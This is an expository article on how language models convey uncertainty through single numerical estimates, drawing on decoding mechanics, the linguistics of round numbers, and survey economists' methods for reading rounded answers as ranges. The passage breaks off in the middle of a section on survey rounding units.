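# How language models express uncertainty in single numerical estimates

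## What a single number leaves out

Large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, are often asked for quantities such as a town's population, the length of a drive, or next year's inflation rate. They usually reply with a point estimate, which is a single number. Some point estimates rest on firm information and others on hardly any, and readers would like to know which kind they have been given. People who are unsure often give round numbers, such as 40,000 when someone with the census table would say 38,612. Survey economists call the resulting cluster of answers at round values heaping, and they have used it to build measures of uncertainty. It is disputed whether language models' numbers reflect uncertainty in a similar way.

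### One town, several good answers

In an invented example, someone asks a language model for the population of a little-known town. The model's training text contained little information about the town, so many populations remain possible, some more probable than others. The probabilities that a person or model gives to the possible values of a quantity form a predictive distribution. Here the distribution is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the population follows a bell curve. This shape suits populations because a town cannot have fewer than zero inhabitants but can easily have three times as many as expected. The median is 40,000, so the population is as likely to be above that figure as below it, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from about 14,500 to about 110,000.

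Unlike a bell curve, a lognormal curve has its peak, midpoint and average in different places. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm (0.789 in this example), the mode, or most probable value, is the median times exp(−σ²), or about 21,500. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), or about 54,600. All three are defensible answers, and the choice between them depends on the consequences of an error.

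If the penalty is the size of the error, raising the answer by one inhabitant increases the penalty if the town is smaller than the answer and reduces it if the town is larger. The best answer is therefore the median, which has equal probability on both sides. If the penalty is the square of the error, a few very large misses dominate, and the long upper tail pulls the best answer up to the mean. If every miss is equally bad, the best answer is the mode, the single most likely value. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Tilmann Gneiting, 2009) works out further cases, including errors measured as a share of the true value or of the estimate. For the invented town, these rules give the following answers.

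| Penalty for error | Best point estimate | Value for the town |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every miss | Mode | about 21,500 |
| Size of the error | Median | 40,000 |
| Square of the error | Mean | about 54,600 |
| Error as a share of the true value | Median after giving small values more weight | about 21,500 |
| Error as a share of the estimate | Median after giving large values more weight | about 74,500 |
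| Size of the error, with underestimates nine times as costly | 90th percentile | about 110,000 |

These answers differ by a factor of five, though they all come from the same information. The chance that the town is larger than the mode is about 78%, and the chance that it is smaller than the mean is about 65%, so a reader would be wrong to take either number as the middle of the possibilities. Gneiting concludes that it makes little sense to request "some" point forecast and then grade it with "some" measure of error. The person asking should either announce the penalty beforehand or name the feature wanted, such as the mean or a particular percentile. He cites the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who had observed that forecasters asked for their "best prediction" are not told what "best" means, so some may report means and others medians or other percentiles. Chatbot users also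 rarely specify what they mean by the best estimate.

The mean, median and mode all leave out the spread. A second invented model, with much better information on the same town, also has a median of 40,000, but its 80% range runs only from about 37,500 to 42,600. Its mode is 39,900 and its mean is 40,050, so all three round to 40,000 to the nearest thousand. The first model also gives 40,000 when it reports its median, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell the two models apart. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), a paper on predicting sales, reserves the word "forecast" for the full predictive distribution and treats a point estimate as a summary of it.

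### Missing knowledge and variable outcomes

The town's population on a given day is a fixed fact, so looking it up in the municipal register would remove all the uncertainty in the model's estimate. Other quantities stay uncertain no matter how much one looks up. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, use the example of a drive through Manhattan from the South Ferry terminal to Columbus Circle. Even if a model had the distance, time of day and approximate traffic right, the drive would take longer on some trips than on others. They argue that a reliable aid should therefore answer with a range, such as 20 to 45 minutes, instead of "20 minutes", and ideally state what share of the possible outcomes the range covers.

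They call this second source of uncertainty outcome variability (the older term is aleatory uncertainty) and the first model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty). In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) distinguish between what people cannot know and what they do not yet know but could, at least in theory, find out. Their example is a coin that has landed but is hidden under someone's hand. The result is now a fact, but anyone who has not seen it will still put the probability of heads at one half, the same as before the toss. A probability alone therefore does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

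The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. A model with poor information on Manhattan traffic is unsure how long a typical journey takes, and journeys also vary. More information would remove only the uncertainty about the typical journey. So a wide range for the town suggests that the model lacks information, while a wide range for the drive may come from a model that has all the information there is.

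Prabhudesai and colleagues add a third source of uncertainty, the ambiguous question. If someone asks for a car's fuel economy without specifying city or highway driving, the question has two correct answers. The invented town has a milder form of the same problem, since "the population" may refer to the municipality or to the built-up area around it, and to this year or to the last census. Two answers to such a question can differ widely even when no knowledge is missing, and the remedy is to ask the user what they meant.

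### How a language model writes a number

*RELISH* (2026), a paper on numerical prediction with language models, explains that models ordinarily generate a number as text. They produce this text in tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and early Llama models have one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. Generating "40000" takes five steps with the first method and could take as few as two with the second.

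At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and rescaling the results to add up to one. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. The probability of a whole numeral is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and in this sense a model has a distribution over numbers whenever it writes one. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives this product for numerals with a fixed number of digits. For 40000, it is the probability of a 4, times that of a 0 after 4, times that of a 0 after 40, and so on to the last digit. If the length isn't fixed, the product also includes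 the probability of stopping there.

The decoding rule determines how the model picks a number from that distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this token need not begin the most probable numeral. Suppose that the model writes the invented town's population one digit at a time, without a comma, and that its probabilities match the lognormal distribution exactly. The most probable first digit is then 1, at about 25%, because it covers populations from 10,000 to 19,999 and from 100,000 to 199,999. The digit 2 has about 18%. Greedy decoding therefore writes 1, which rules out the mode, the median and the mean, because none of them begins with 1.

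For shorter answers, greedy decoding comes close to choosing the mode, the most probable answer. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) explains why that can be a poor choice. In its constructed example, a model guesses how many stars a reviewer gave a keyboard, and puts 30% on one star, 30% on three and 40% on five. Guessing five, the mode, is off by 1.8 stars on average, while guessing three, the median, is off by 1.4. Choosing the mode is right when only exact matches count, but with numbers people usually also care how far off the guess is.

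Other rules draw the next token at random. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists the common ones: top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p. The program also divides the scores by a setting called temperature before applying the softmax. A low temperature makes the distribution more peaked, and a high one makes it flatter. The scatter of a model's answers therefore depends partly on the chosen settings. Near a temperature of zero, the model will return the same number every time it is given the same question, whether the distribution behind that number is narrow or wide.

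When a model writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate, the probabilities of the final digits may not reflect the uncertainty in the earlier steps. Each token's probability depends on the text so far, so a model that has just written a calculation ending in 40,000 may repeat that figure with near certainty, even though the calculation could easily have gone differently several lines earlier.

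The reader of a chat window sees none of these probabilities, only the tokens that the rule picked. Software developers used to be able to see more, but with some recent models they no longer can. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message stating that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though one contributor still obtained some from GPT-5.1. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value a developer sends.

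### Where uncertainty can show

A reader can still see uncertainty about the town in the rounding of the number, the words around it, an explicit range, or the variation between repeated answers.

Every number is written to some level of rounding, whether or not the rounding is meant as a signal. A model could write 40,000 or 39,872. The second figure is more precise, in that it is stated more finely, but it may well be further from the truth. The rounding unit is the step to which a number is rounded, such as 10 or 1,000, and a rounded number stands for an interval one unit wide. Yan and colleagues, for example, treat a measurement of 1.2 as anything from 1.15 up to 1.25. By the same logic, 40,000 stands for 35,000 to 45,000 if the unit is 10,000, and for 39,500 to 40,500 if the unit is 1,000, but the zeros don't show which unit was used. Even the wider interval contains only about 13% of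 the first model's probability, so a reader who took the rounding for a full account of the uncertainty would think that model far surer than it is.

Words can convey some of the same information. A hedge, such as "about", "roughly" or "probably", weakens commitment to an answer. A range, such as "between 14,500 and 110,000", conveys more, and more still if it comes with the probability that it contains the true value. Van der Bles and colleagues rank nine ways of expressing uncertainty by how much detail about its size they can convey. A full probability distribution ranks first, followed by numerical summaries such as a 95% interval, and then by rounded figures and bare ranges. Verbal qualifiers such as "around x" rank fifth. An answer with no mention of uncertainty ranks eighth, and an explicit denial that there is any ranks last. A bare "40,000" could belong to the third rank or the eighth,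 depending on whether it was rounded to show that it is approximate or just happened to be a round number.

The variation between repeated answers has no rank on this scale because nobody writes it as a message. A reader can see it only by asking the same question many times and comparing the replies, and it depends on the decoding rule as well as the model.

### Checking ranges against the truth

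A range with a stated probability, or stated interval, has one advantage over a round number or an "about", which is that anyone who knows the true values can count how many of the intervals contain them. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model gives 90% intervals for the populations of 20 towns, and the census figure falls inside 13 of them. The share of intervals that contain the true value is their coverage, here 65%. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so calibrated 90% intervals would have contained about 18 of the 20 figures. These intervals were too narrow, a fault that psychologists call overprecision. Calibration also applies to single probabilities. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that when a calibrated model gives answers with a confidence of 0.45, they should be correct 45 times out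 of 100 on average.

Luck affects small counts. If each of the 20 intervals had a 90% chance of containing the true value, independently of the others, about one set in 400 would have 13 hits or fewer, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a score that low. About one set in eight would have 16 or fewer. Detecting moderate miscalibration takes many more than 20 questions, and no count can show whether a particular interval, such as the 14,500 to 110,000 for the invented town, was well judged.

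Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the intervals are. A model could answer "between 0 and 10 million" for 18 of the 20 towns and "between 1 and 2" for the other two, and reach exactly 90% coverage with useless intervals. Researchers therefore also grade intervals with scores that penalize width as well as misses.

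## Why people round, and what listeners infer

A round number can reveal uncertainty only if speakers round for a reason that listeners can work out. Linguists have studied both why speakers round and what listeners infer, mostly with number words in ordinary conversation. Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* starts with a road sign near Zurich airport that warns drivers of a stop sign 103 meters ahead. Visitors find it ridiculously precise, but a sign saying 100 meters would attract no attention, because drivers would take it to mean roughly 100. Krifka proposes the general principle that round number words tend to be understood as approximate when people use them to measure or count something.

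Whether a number is round depends on the scale in use. Krifka observes that someone who waited "forty-five minutes" may well have waited 42 or 50, while "forty minutes" sounds more exact, although 40 is the rounder number on a scale of tens. This is because people divide hours into quarters, and on a quarter-hour scale, 45 stands for anything from 38 to 52 minutes. The number 40 isn't on that scale, so a listener has to assume a finer one. For the same reason, "eighteen months" gives a child's age less exactly than "twenty months".

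### Close enough to the truth

If someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock and she came fifteen seconds later, it would be unreasonable to complain. The linguist Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, holds that the statement is false but close enough to the truth for practical purposes. The phrase "three o'clock" has what he calls a pragmatic halo, a set of other times that differ from its literal meaning only in ways the people talking can ignore. Words such as "exactly" narrow the halo, and its width also depends on what is at stake. In one of his examples, attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep can say "the townspeople are asleep" while a few insomniacs are still up at home, but not while the lookouts are awake.

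On this account, a speaker can round without being unsure. Lauer's *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* gives the example of a speaker who knows that 489 people attended a rally but says five hundred did. Lauer complains that Lasersohn did not discuss why listeners accept such statements, but Lasersohn does sketch an answer in a footnote. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation expect one another to follow certain maxims. The maxim of quality is to tell the truth, and the maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. These can conflict. A strictly true report of Mary's arrival would have to mention seconds that nobody cares about, so the speaker gives up a little truth to avoid useless detail. If Mary had come several hours after three, the missing detail would matter, and avoiding it would not excuse the inaccuracy.

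Doubt gives speakers another reason to be vague. Krifka cites the physicist Pierre Duhem, who wrote in 1904 that more precision means less certainty, and vice versa. If someone's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, for example, their estimate will be right to the nearest unit about 4% of the time and within 5 units about 38% of the time. Krifka also mentions that people may prefer to speak vaguely to avoid losing face if they turn out to be wrong, a motive the anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan described in rural Madagascar.

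### Reasoning back from the number

Krifka first assumed that people generally prefer approximate interpretations. He gave this up because it fails in simple cases. For example, someone who offers a car for a thousand euros will not accept less from a buyer who argues that round numbers are approximate. In his later account, Krifka assumes only that speakers prefer shorter expressions, and he explains approximate interpretations by how listeners reason about the speaker.

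In his example, someone reports a whole number between 1 and 100. The listener gives each value a probability of 0.01 and thinks the speaker is equally likely to be exact or to be approximating to within about a tenth. If the speaker says "thirty-eight", the listener can reason that someone who was approximating could also have said "thirty-seven" or "forty", and would have chosen "forty" because it is shorter. The speaker didn't, so the listener infers that "thirty-eight" is exact.

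Now suppose the speaker says "forty". An exact speaker says this only if the value is 40, which has a probability of 0.01. An approximating speaker says it for any value from about 36 to 44, and Krifka gives that range a probability of 0.08. An approximating speaker is therefore eight times as likely to say "forty", so the listener should prefer the approximate interpretation. If the two interpretations start out equally likely, the probability that the speaker was approximating rises from 50% to 8/9, or about 89%.

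The result depends on those starting odds. If only one speaker in ten approximates, the listener compares 0.1 × 0.08 with 0.9 × 0.01, and the probability that a speaker who says "forty" is approximating is about 47%. In an arithmetic lesson, where hardly anyone approximates, "forty" means 40. Krifka allows that a context that calls for exactness can override the usual interpretation. A listener who has no idea how often a speaker rounds, or why, can't do the calculation with any confidence.

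The calculation also doesn't show that the speaker is unsure. The listener can infer that "forty" probably covers a range, but the speaker may know exactly where in that range the value lies, like the person who counted 489 people at the rally.

### Why rounding is cheap for the unsure

To infer doubt from approximation, we need a reason why unsure people would round more than others. One reason is that rounding makes their estimates only slightly less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10 moves a number by up to 5 in either direction. If the unrounded estimates are spread evenly between the multiples of 10, every shift in that range is equally probable, and the variance of the shift (its average squared size) is 10²/12, or about 8.3. For a rounding unit u, it is u²/12. If the shift is unrelated to the error already in the estimate, the two variances add up.

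Rounding to the nearest 10 adds about 8.3 to the variance of a person's errors. For an unsure person whose typical error (standard deviation) is 10, the variance rises from 100 to 108.3 and the typical error rises to 10.4, an increase of 4%. For a well-informed person whose typical error is 2, the variance rises from 4 to 12.3 and the typical error rises to 3.5, an increase of 76%.

| Typical error before rounding | Rounded to nearest 1 | Nearest 5 | Nearest 10 | Nearest 50 |
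|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 17.6 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 52.0 |

Rounding to a unit equal to the typical error increases the error by about 4%, whatever its size. Someone willing to accept 5% more error can use a unit about 1.1 times their typical error. If people chose the coarsest unit that kept the added error within such a limit, a listener could infer from the unit roughly how large they expect their error to be. Survey economists build on a similar idea.

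The two models of the invented town differ in this way. The well-informed model has a standard deviation of about 2,000 inhabitants. If it rounded its estimates for many such towns to the nearest 10,000, its typical error would rise to about 3,500. The other model's typical error is around 50,000, and the same rounding would increase it by less than 1%.

However, the bottom row of the table shows that a very unsure person loses nothing by answering to the nearest unit. Rounding loses accuracy for well-informed people, which is why they should avoid coarse numbers when accuracy matters, but this doesn't force unsure people to use them. A precise number is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless something else, such as effort, modesty or fear of looking foolish, pushes unsure people toward round ones.

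### What listeners do with round numbers

Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, tested whether listeners reason as Krifka suggests. In their first experiment, 420 speakers of American English read statements such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", learned the real count, and judged whether each statement was a reasonable description of it. Some participants saw multiples of ten between 20 and 90, and others saw numbers two higher, such as 32. When the statement was off by three, the estimated odds of accepting a round number were about 12 times the odds of accepting a non-round one, although the uncertainty is large (from 3 to 43 times). When it was off by seven, the ratio was about six, so people evidently know that speakers round.

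The later experiments tested what people took the speaker to mean. In one, 236 participants read John's statement about the marbles and then accepted or rejected the sentence "According to what John said, there are 27–33 marbles in the red bowl." They accepted it 86% of the time if John had said "about 30", 6% if he had said "exactly 30", and 10% if he had given a plain number. Whether the plain number was round made almost no difference. On Krifka's account, the acceptance rate for a plain "30" should have been much closer to the rate for "about 30".

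Participants might have rejected 27–33 because they had a different range in mind, and the practice questions might have taught them to accept a range only when the number came with "about". Katzir and Ariel therefore repeated the experiment with 234 people, without practice questions and with "close to 30" in place of the range. Acceptance rose to 37% for plain numbers, but people again treated round and non-round numbers alike. In a final experiment, 420 people judged whether the speaker was right, and only 15% accepted a number that was off by three. They were slightly more lenient with round numbers when the real count was lower than the stated one. Katzir and Ariel conclude that people recognize that speakers may round but don't normally reason from this when they interpret a number.

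This is good evidence about small counts without any context, since no number was above 92 and the participants did not know why anyone wanted to know about the marbles. It is less clear how far the finding extends. The experiments measured what people thought the speaker had said, but a reader of an estimate usually cares more about where the true value might be. A person can agree that John said 30 and reject "27–33" as a report of his words, while still expecting a recount to give 31.

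Other studies have found more tolerance for rounding. Katzir and Ariel cite work by Beltrama and Schwarz in which a speaker said 200 when the real value was 207.06, and 35% to 45% of participants, depending on the kind of person speaking, called the speaker right. Those were measurements, which people may treat more loosely than counts. *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013) reports user studies in which readers took unhedged round numbers as approximations and non-round numbers as precise. Populations and driving times are more like those measurements than like marbles in a bowl, but because the studies disagree, a speaker can't count on listeners to take a bare round number as approximate.

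### Precision as a sign of confidence

Listeners also use precision to judge the speaker. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Oppenheimer and colleagues. In the first, volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some in whole numbers (21 miles) and some with decimals (20.85 miles). They judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident. In the second, a price-guessing game modeled on a television show, players could use suggestions from an audience, and they preferred advisers who said something like $63 to those who said something like $60.

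In both cases, the players were responding to an appearance of confidence, because the extra digits did not show that the adviser knew more. According to the account of the experiments, charlatans could exploit this. An honest but unsure person who passes on every digit of a calculation may also receive more trust than the estimate deserves.

These results don't contradict Katzir and Ariel's. A listener may take "30 marbles" at face value and still feel that someone who said "32" had counted more carefully. This judgment about the speaker, rather than the number, matters most for reading uncertainty from a point estimate.

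### Larger numbers, wider halos

The range of values a round number stands for also depends on its size. Woodin and Lorson examined every number in two large collections of English text and found that large round numbers are over-represented more strongly than small ones. In the British collection, numbers within 10% of 100 occur on average 5.7% as often as 100 itself, while numbers within 10% of 1,000 occur only 0.4% as often as 1,000. A natural explanation is that writers use 1,000 in place of many nearby values.

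The true values can't be determined from text alone, so the researchers also studied jigsaw puzzles, whose pieces can be counted. A later version of the analysis covers 34 puzzles, only 15 of which contained the exact number printed on the box. The 19 puzzles labeled as 1,000 pieces were off by an average of 3.4 pieces, and one labeled as 13,200 pieces had 13,224. The sample is small, and more than half of it comes from two brands. The percentage errors also didn't grow with puzzle size. The worst were 2%, for a box of 200 and a box of 1,500, while the largest puzzle was off by only 0.2%.

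The same number of zeros can mean different things at different magnitudes. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 is drastic for a village of 2,300 people but hardly noticeable for a city of two million. To infer doubt from a rounding unit, a listener has to compare it with the size of the number and with how people usually report that kind of quantity.

### Doubt, the listener's needs, and habit

The puzzle makers also show that people can round a long way even when they are sure of the exact number. They know how many pieces they cut, and one brand prints a note on how far its piece counts differ from the number on the cover. They round because buyers want to know whether a puzzle is large or small. Katzir and Ariel describe a study by Van der Henst and colleagues in which people who were asked for the time were much more likely to give a round answer than an exact one, such as 6:15 when it was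 6:13. In another study, by Mühlenbernd and Solt, participants who knew the precise time of a car accident rounded it more often when talking to a neighbor than when giving a witness statement at a police station. Since they knew the precise time in both cases, the difference must come from what the listener needed.

People also round out of habit and because round numbers are easier to use. Experiments summarized by Katzir and Ariel show that people remember round numbers better and recognize them faster. Some round numbers also come to mind because they have short names, and Krifka found a sign of this by comparing Norwegian with Danish. Norwegian has a simple word for fifty, *femti*, and in 2005 Google found it about 81,000 times on Norwegian web pages, compared with 39,000 times for forty and 19,000 for sixty. Danish number words are partly based on twenties, which makes the word for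 fifty, *halvtreds*, longer than those for forty and sixty. On Danish pages, fifty was the rarest of the three, appearing about 15,500 times, compared with 27,000 for forty and 36,000 for sixty. Danes are presumably no surer than Norwegians about quantities near fifty, so the counts suggest that language itself influences which round numbers people choose, although they are crude and Danish writers may switch to digits when a word is long.

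When people round for several reasons, a round number is weaker evidence that they are unsure. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who each report a number, 20 round to the nearest ten because they are unsure, 20 because the listener needs no more detail, and 20 out of habit. The other 40 give exact figures, four of which happen to end in zero. Of the 64 people who report a multiple of ten, 60 are rounding and 20 are unsure. A listener who hears a multiple of ten can therefore be 94% sure that the number is approximate, but only 31% sure that the speaker is in doubt, up from 20% before hearing it. A non-round number rules out doubt in this example, but only because every unsure person rounds. If half of them gave a figure such as 43 instead, 10 of the 46 people with non-round answers would be unsure (22%), as would 10 of the 54 with round answers (19%).

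Researchers can separate the causes of rounding by changing one at a time. Moving the conversation from the neighbor's garden to the police station changes what the listener needs. Comparing one person's answers across several questions helps distinguish habit from doubt, because a habitual rounder will round everything, while someone who rounds out of doubt will be more precise about familiar things. If researchers control how much people know, any resulting change in rounding must come from knowledge. Researchers can't make any of these comparisons when they have only a single round number and know nothing else about the speaker.

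### The case against rounding

Some forecasters think that unsure speakers should not round, because rounding makes even a shaky best guess worse. If someone's best estimate of a probability is 37%, saying "roughly 40%" loses part of what they know. It also doesn't convey the doubt clearly, because "roughly 40%" could mean 38% to 42% or 20% to 60%, and a bare "40%" could be exact. These forecasters would instead state the precise figure and say how easily it would change: "37%, but with another hour's work I would expect to move by about 10 points."

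Rounding also causes larger errors when others use the number in further calculations. Suppose a researcher estimates a town's population by multiplying 14,400 households by 2.4 people per household, which gives 34,560. If a colleague had first rounded these figures to 10,000 and 2, the estimate would be 20,000, about two-fifths lower, even though neither rounding looks outrageous by itself.

The extra digits in an estimate may carry some signal, contrary to a common defense of rounding. Someone who can't reliably tell a 42% chance from a 43% chance may still lean slightly in the right direction when choosing between them. If so, rounding should make their estimates at least slightly worse on average.

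Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested how rounding affects accuracy, using forecasts from a large tournament in which people gave probabilities for political events. Rounding the probabilities into seven bins made even mediocre forecasters significantly less accurate. In related tests, rounding to the nearest ten percentage points did not make ordinary forecasters detectably less accurate, but it did reduce the accuracy of superforecasters, a group selected for exceptional accuracy. Rounding to the nearest five points did not make the superforecasters significantly less accurate.

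The arithmetic of rounding explains this pattern. Such tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Rounding should raise the average score by about u²/12, just as it raised the variance of the estimates above. That is 0.0017 for seven equal bins, 0.0008 for steps of ten points and 0.0002 for steps of five. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For a forecaster who does little better than that, rounding to seven bins makes the score less than 1% worse, while for one who scores 0.05 it makes the score over 3% worse. Rounding therefore makes forecasts slightly worse, as the objection predicts, but the difference is too small to detect among ordinary forecasters.

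However, the tournament tested only half of the proposal. It showed that precise probabilities contain information, all of which a scoring formula can use. People use digits differently, and the best argument for rounding depends on how they use them. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) randomly assigned people to read news stories with either precise or round numbers, then asked them to recall the numbers approximately and make estimates from them. Those who read round numbers came closer to the precise values, apparently because the extra digits made the rest harder to remember.

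The objection also assumes that the speaker has room for a second statement. If the precise figure comes with an explanation of how easily it would change, the reader gets a better estimate and a better idea of its reliability than any round number could provide. If the figure stands alone, as it often does in conversation, headlines and tables, its digits are the only clue to the speaker's confidence, and the price-guessing game suggests that readers will treat them as one. For the first model of the invented town, writing 38,600 instead of 40,000 would change the estimate by 1,400 when the typical error is around 50,000. The change would add almost no accuracy, but it could make readers think the model had consulted a register.

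When someone will use the number in a further calculation, it makes sense to keep the digits and round only the final result. A statement of how easily an estimate would change covers only missing knowledge, so for a quantity that varies from case to case, such as the length of the drive through Manhattan, the reader still needs a range. If speakers followed the objectors' advice everywhere, the form of their numbers would no longer reflect their doubt, and a researcher would find no heaping, however unsure the speakers were.

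## How surveys turn rounded answers into a measure of uncertainty

Heaping is easy to find in surveys. If answers fell smoothly across the whole numbers, about one in five would be a multiple of five. Demographers have long known that reported ages pile up on multiples of five, particularly among people with little practice in arithmetic, and economists have found similar piles in reported energy bills. In *Consumer Inflation Uncertainty and the Macroeconomy*, Binder (2014) describes strong heaping in the Michigan Survey of Consumers, which asks about 500 American households each month how much they expect prices to change over the next year. In an average month, 48% of their numerical answers are multiples of five, although actual inflation was a multiple of five only 10% of the time.

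Demographers measure heaping, the clustering of answers at certain values, with the Whipple index, which divides the share of answers at a value by the share expected without heaping. *Measuring Uncertainty Based on Rounding* (Binder, 2015) bases the expected share on actual inflation. Multiples of five make up 48% of answers, compared with an expected 10%, so their combined index is 4.8.

An index of this kind measures how much a group rounds, but it doesn't show who rounds or how coarsely. To learn more, economists compare either many answers from the same person or one answer each from many people.

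### Many answers from one person

*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) analyzes answers to 38 questions from the 2006 round of the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans over 50 every two years. The questions asked for the percent chance of future events, such as living to 75, losing a job, or a rise in the value of mutual funds. Respondents could choose any number from 0 to 100, but few chose one that wasn't a multiple of five. Ying (2017), who repeated the analysis in a bachelor's thesis with the same title, tabulates the answers to 16 of the questions, and at most about 3% of respondents gave such a number on any of them. The instructions may have encouraged rounding, since their examples were a 10% and an 80% chance of rain.

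An answer of 40 could be exact, or it could stand for anything from 35 to 45. Manski and Molinari proposed looking at the person's other answers to judge which is more likely. If those are 20, 70 and 90, the person probably rounds to the nearest ten. If one of those answers is 37, the person evidently uses finer numbers when they want to.

The procedure starts by sorting each answer into one of nine categories:

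- no response
- 0
- 1 to 4
- 50
- 96 to 99
- 100
- a multiple of ten other than 0, 50 and 100
- a multiple of five that is not a multiple of ten
- any other number

The values 0, 50 and 100 have their own categories because people may use them very loosely. Each person gets one of seven response patterns, based on their least rounded answer. Someone who answered 10, 30 and 65 belongs with the people who use multiples of five, because 65 is not a multiple of ten. Each answer then becomes a range one rounding unit wide, centered on that answer and cut off at 0 and 100.

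| Response pattern | Share of respondents, 2006 | Rounding unit | Example of an answer and its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers at all | 2.5% | Unknown | None: 0 to 100 |
| Only 0 or 100 | 1.9% | 100 | 100: 50 to 100 |
| Only 0, 50 or 100, with at least one 50 | 2.3% | 50 | 50: 25 to 75 |
| Multiples of ten, at least one of them not 0, 50 or 100 | 26.3% | 10 | 40: 35 to 45 |
| Multiples of five, at least one of them not a multiple of ten | 51.3% | 5 | 35: 32.5 to 37.5 |
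| At least one answer of 1–4 or 96–99, otherwise multiples of five | 11.7% | 1 near the ends, 5 elsewhere | 3: 2.5 to 3.5 |
| At least one other number, such as 37 | 3.9% | 1 | 37: 36.5 to 37.5 |

The shares in the table combine all the questions. To assign the ranges, however, Manski and Molinari looked at the pattern of answers within each class of questions, such as those on health, so the same person could have a unit of 10 for one topic and 5 for another.

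### What the ranges do to an average

Suppose three people put their chance of living to 75 at 40%, 50% and 37%. The person who said 40% has used only multiples of ten, and the person who said 50% has used only 0%, 50% and 100%. The answer of 37% has a rounding unit of 1 percentage point.

| Answer | Rounding unit | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 35 | 45 |
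| 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 37 | 1 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| **Mean: 42.3** | | **32.2** | **52.5** |

Taking the answers at face value gives a mean of 42.3%. Replacing each answer with its range allows any mean from 32.2% to 52.5%. Most of that width comes from the person who said 50, whose range is 50 points wide, out of a total of 61 for all three ranges.

Interviewing more people would not narrow the range for the mean. With 300 respondents in the same proportions, the mean could still lie anywhere from 32.2% to 52.5%. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but the procedure makes no assumption about where in each answer's range the true belief lies, so everyone who said 50 might have meant 30.

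Rounding can also distort comparisons between people, as Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) show in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*. In one example, two people round their chance of living past 75 to the nearest 25%. One believes the chance is 40% and the other believes it is 60%, and the more optimistic person works longer hours as a result. Both answer 50%, so a researcher might conclude that they work different hours because they have different tastes for leisure. If their beliefs had been 37% and 38%, they would have answered 25% and 50%. The trivial difference in their beliefs would then look large, and the researcher might conclude that expectations hardly affect how much people work.

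The ranges measure how coarse an answer is, which is different from uncertainty about the event. Someone who says a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads is completely sure of that probability but doesn't know how the coin will land. Manski and Molinari give two reasons why people might round a probability. People may have a precise probability in mind and simplify it for the interviewer, or they may be unable to settle on one, so that "30%" means something between 25% and 35%. The pattern of answers doesn't distinguish these cases, so Manski and Molinari recommend that interviewers ask follow-up questions about how much people rounded and why.

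### Finer at the ends than in the middle

Giustinelli and colleagues later pooled seven rounds of the same survey, from 2002 to 2014, which gave them an average of about 107 answers per person. In the answers of 100 people chosen at random, they noticed that many used finer numbers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and that people chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in five. Both patterns held in the full sample.

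It makes sense for people to be more precise near 0% and 100%. Raising the chance of needing a nursing home from 1% to 5% makes the event five times as likely, while raising it from 51% to 55% makes little difference to most plans.

In the refined procedure, each person has two rounding units for each topic. One applies in the tails of the scale (0–24 and 76–100) and can be 1, 5, 10 or 100. The other applies in the center (25–75) and can be 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. For example, someone might answer four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. The answers in the tails (5 and 85) are multiples of 5 and those in the center (30 and 60) are multiples of 10, so this person's units are 5 in the tails and 10 in the center.

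| Answer | Range with one unit for the whole scale | Range with separate units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 30 | 27.5 to 32.5 | 25 to 35 |
| 60 | 57.5 to 62.5 | 55 to 65 |
| 85 | 82.5 to 87.5 | 82.5 to 87.5 |

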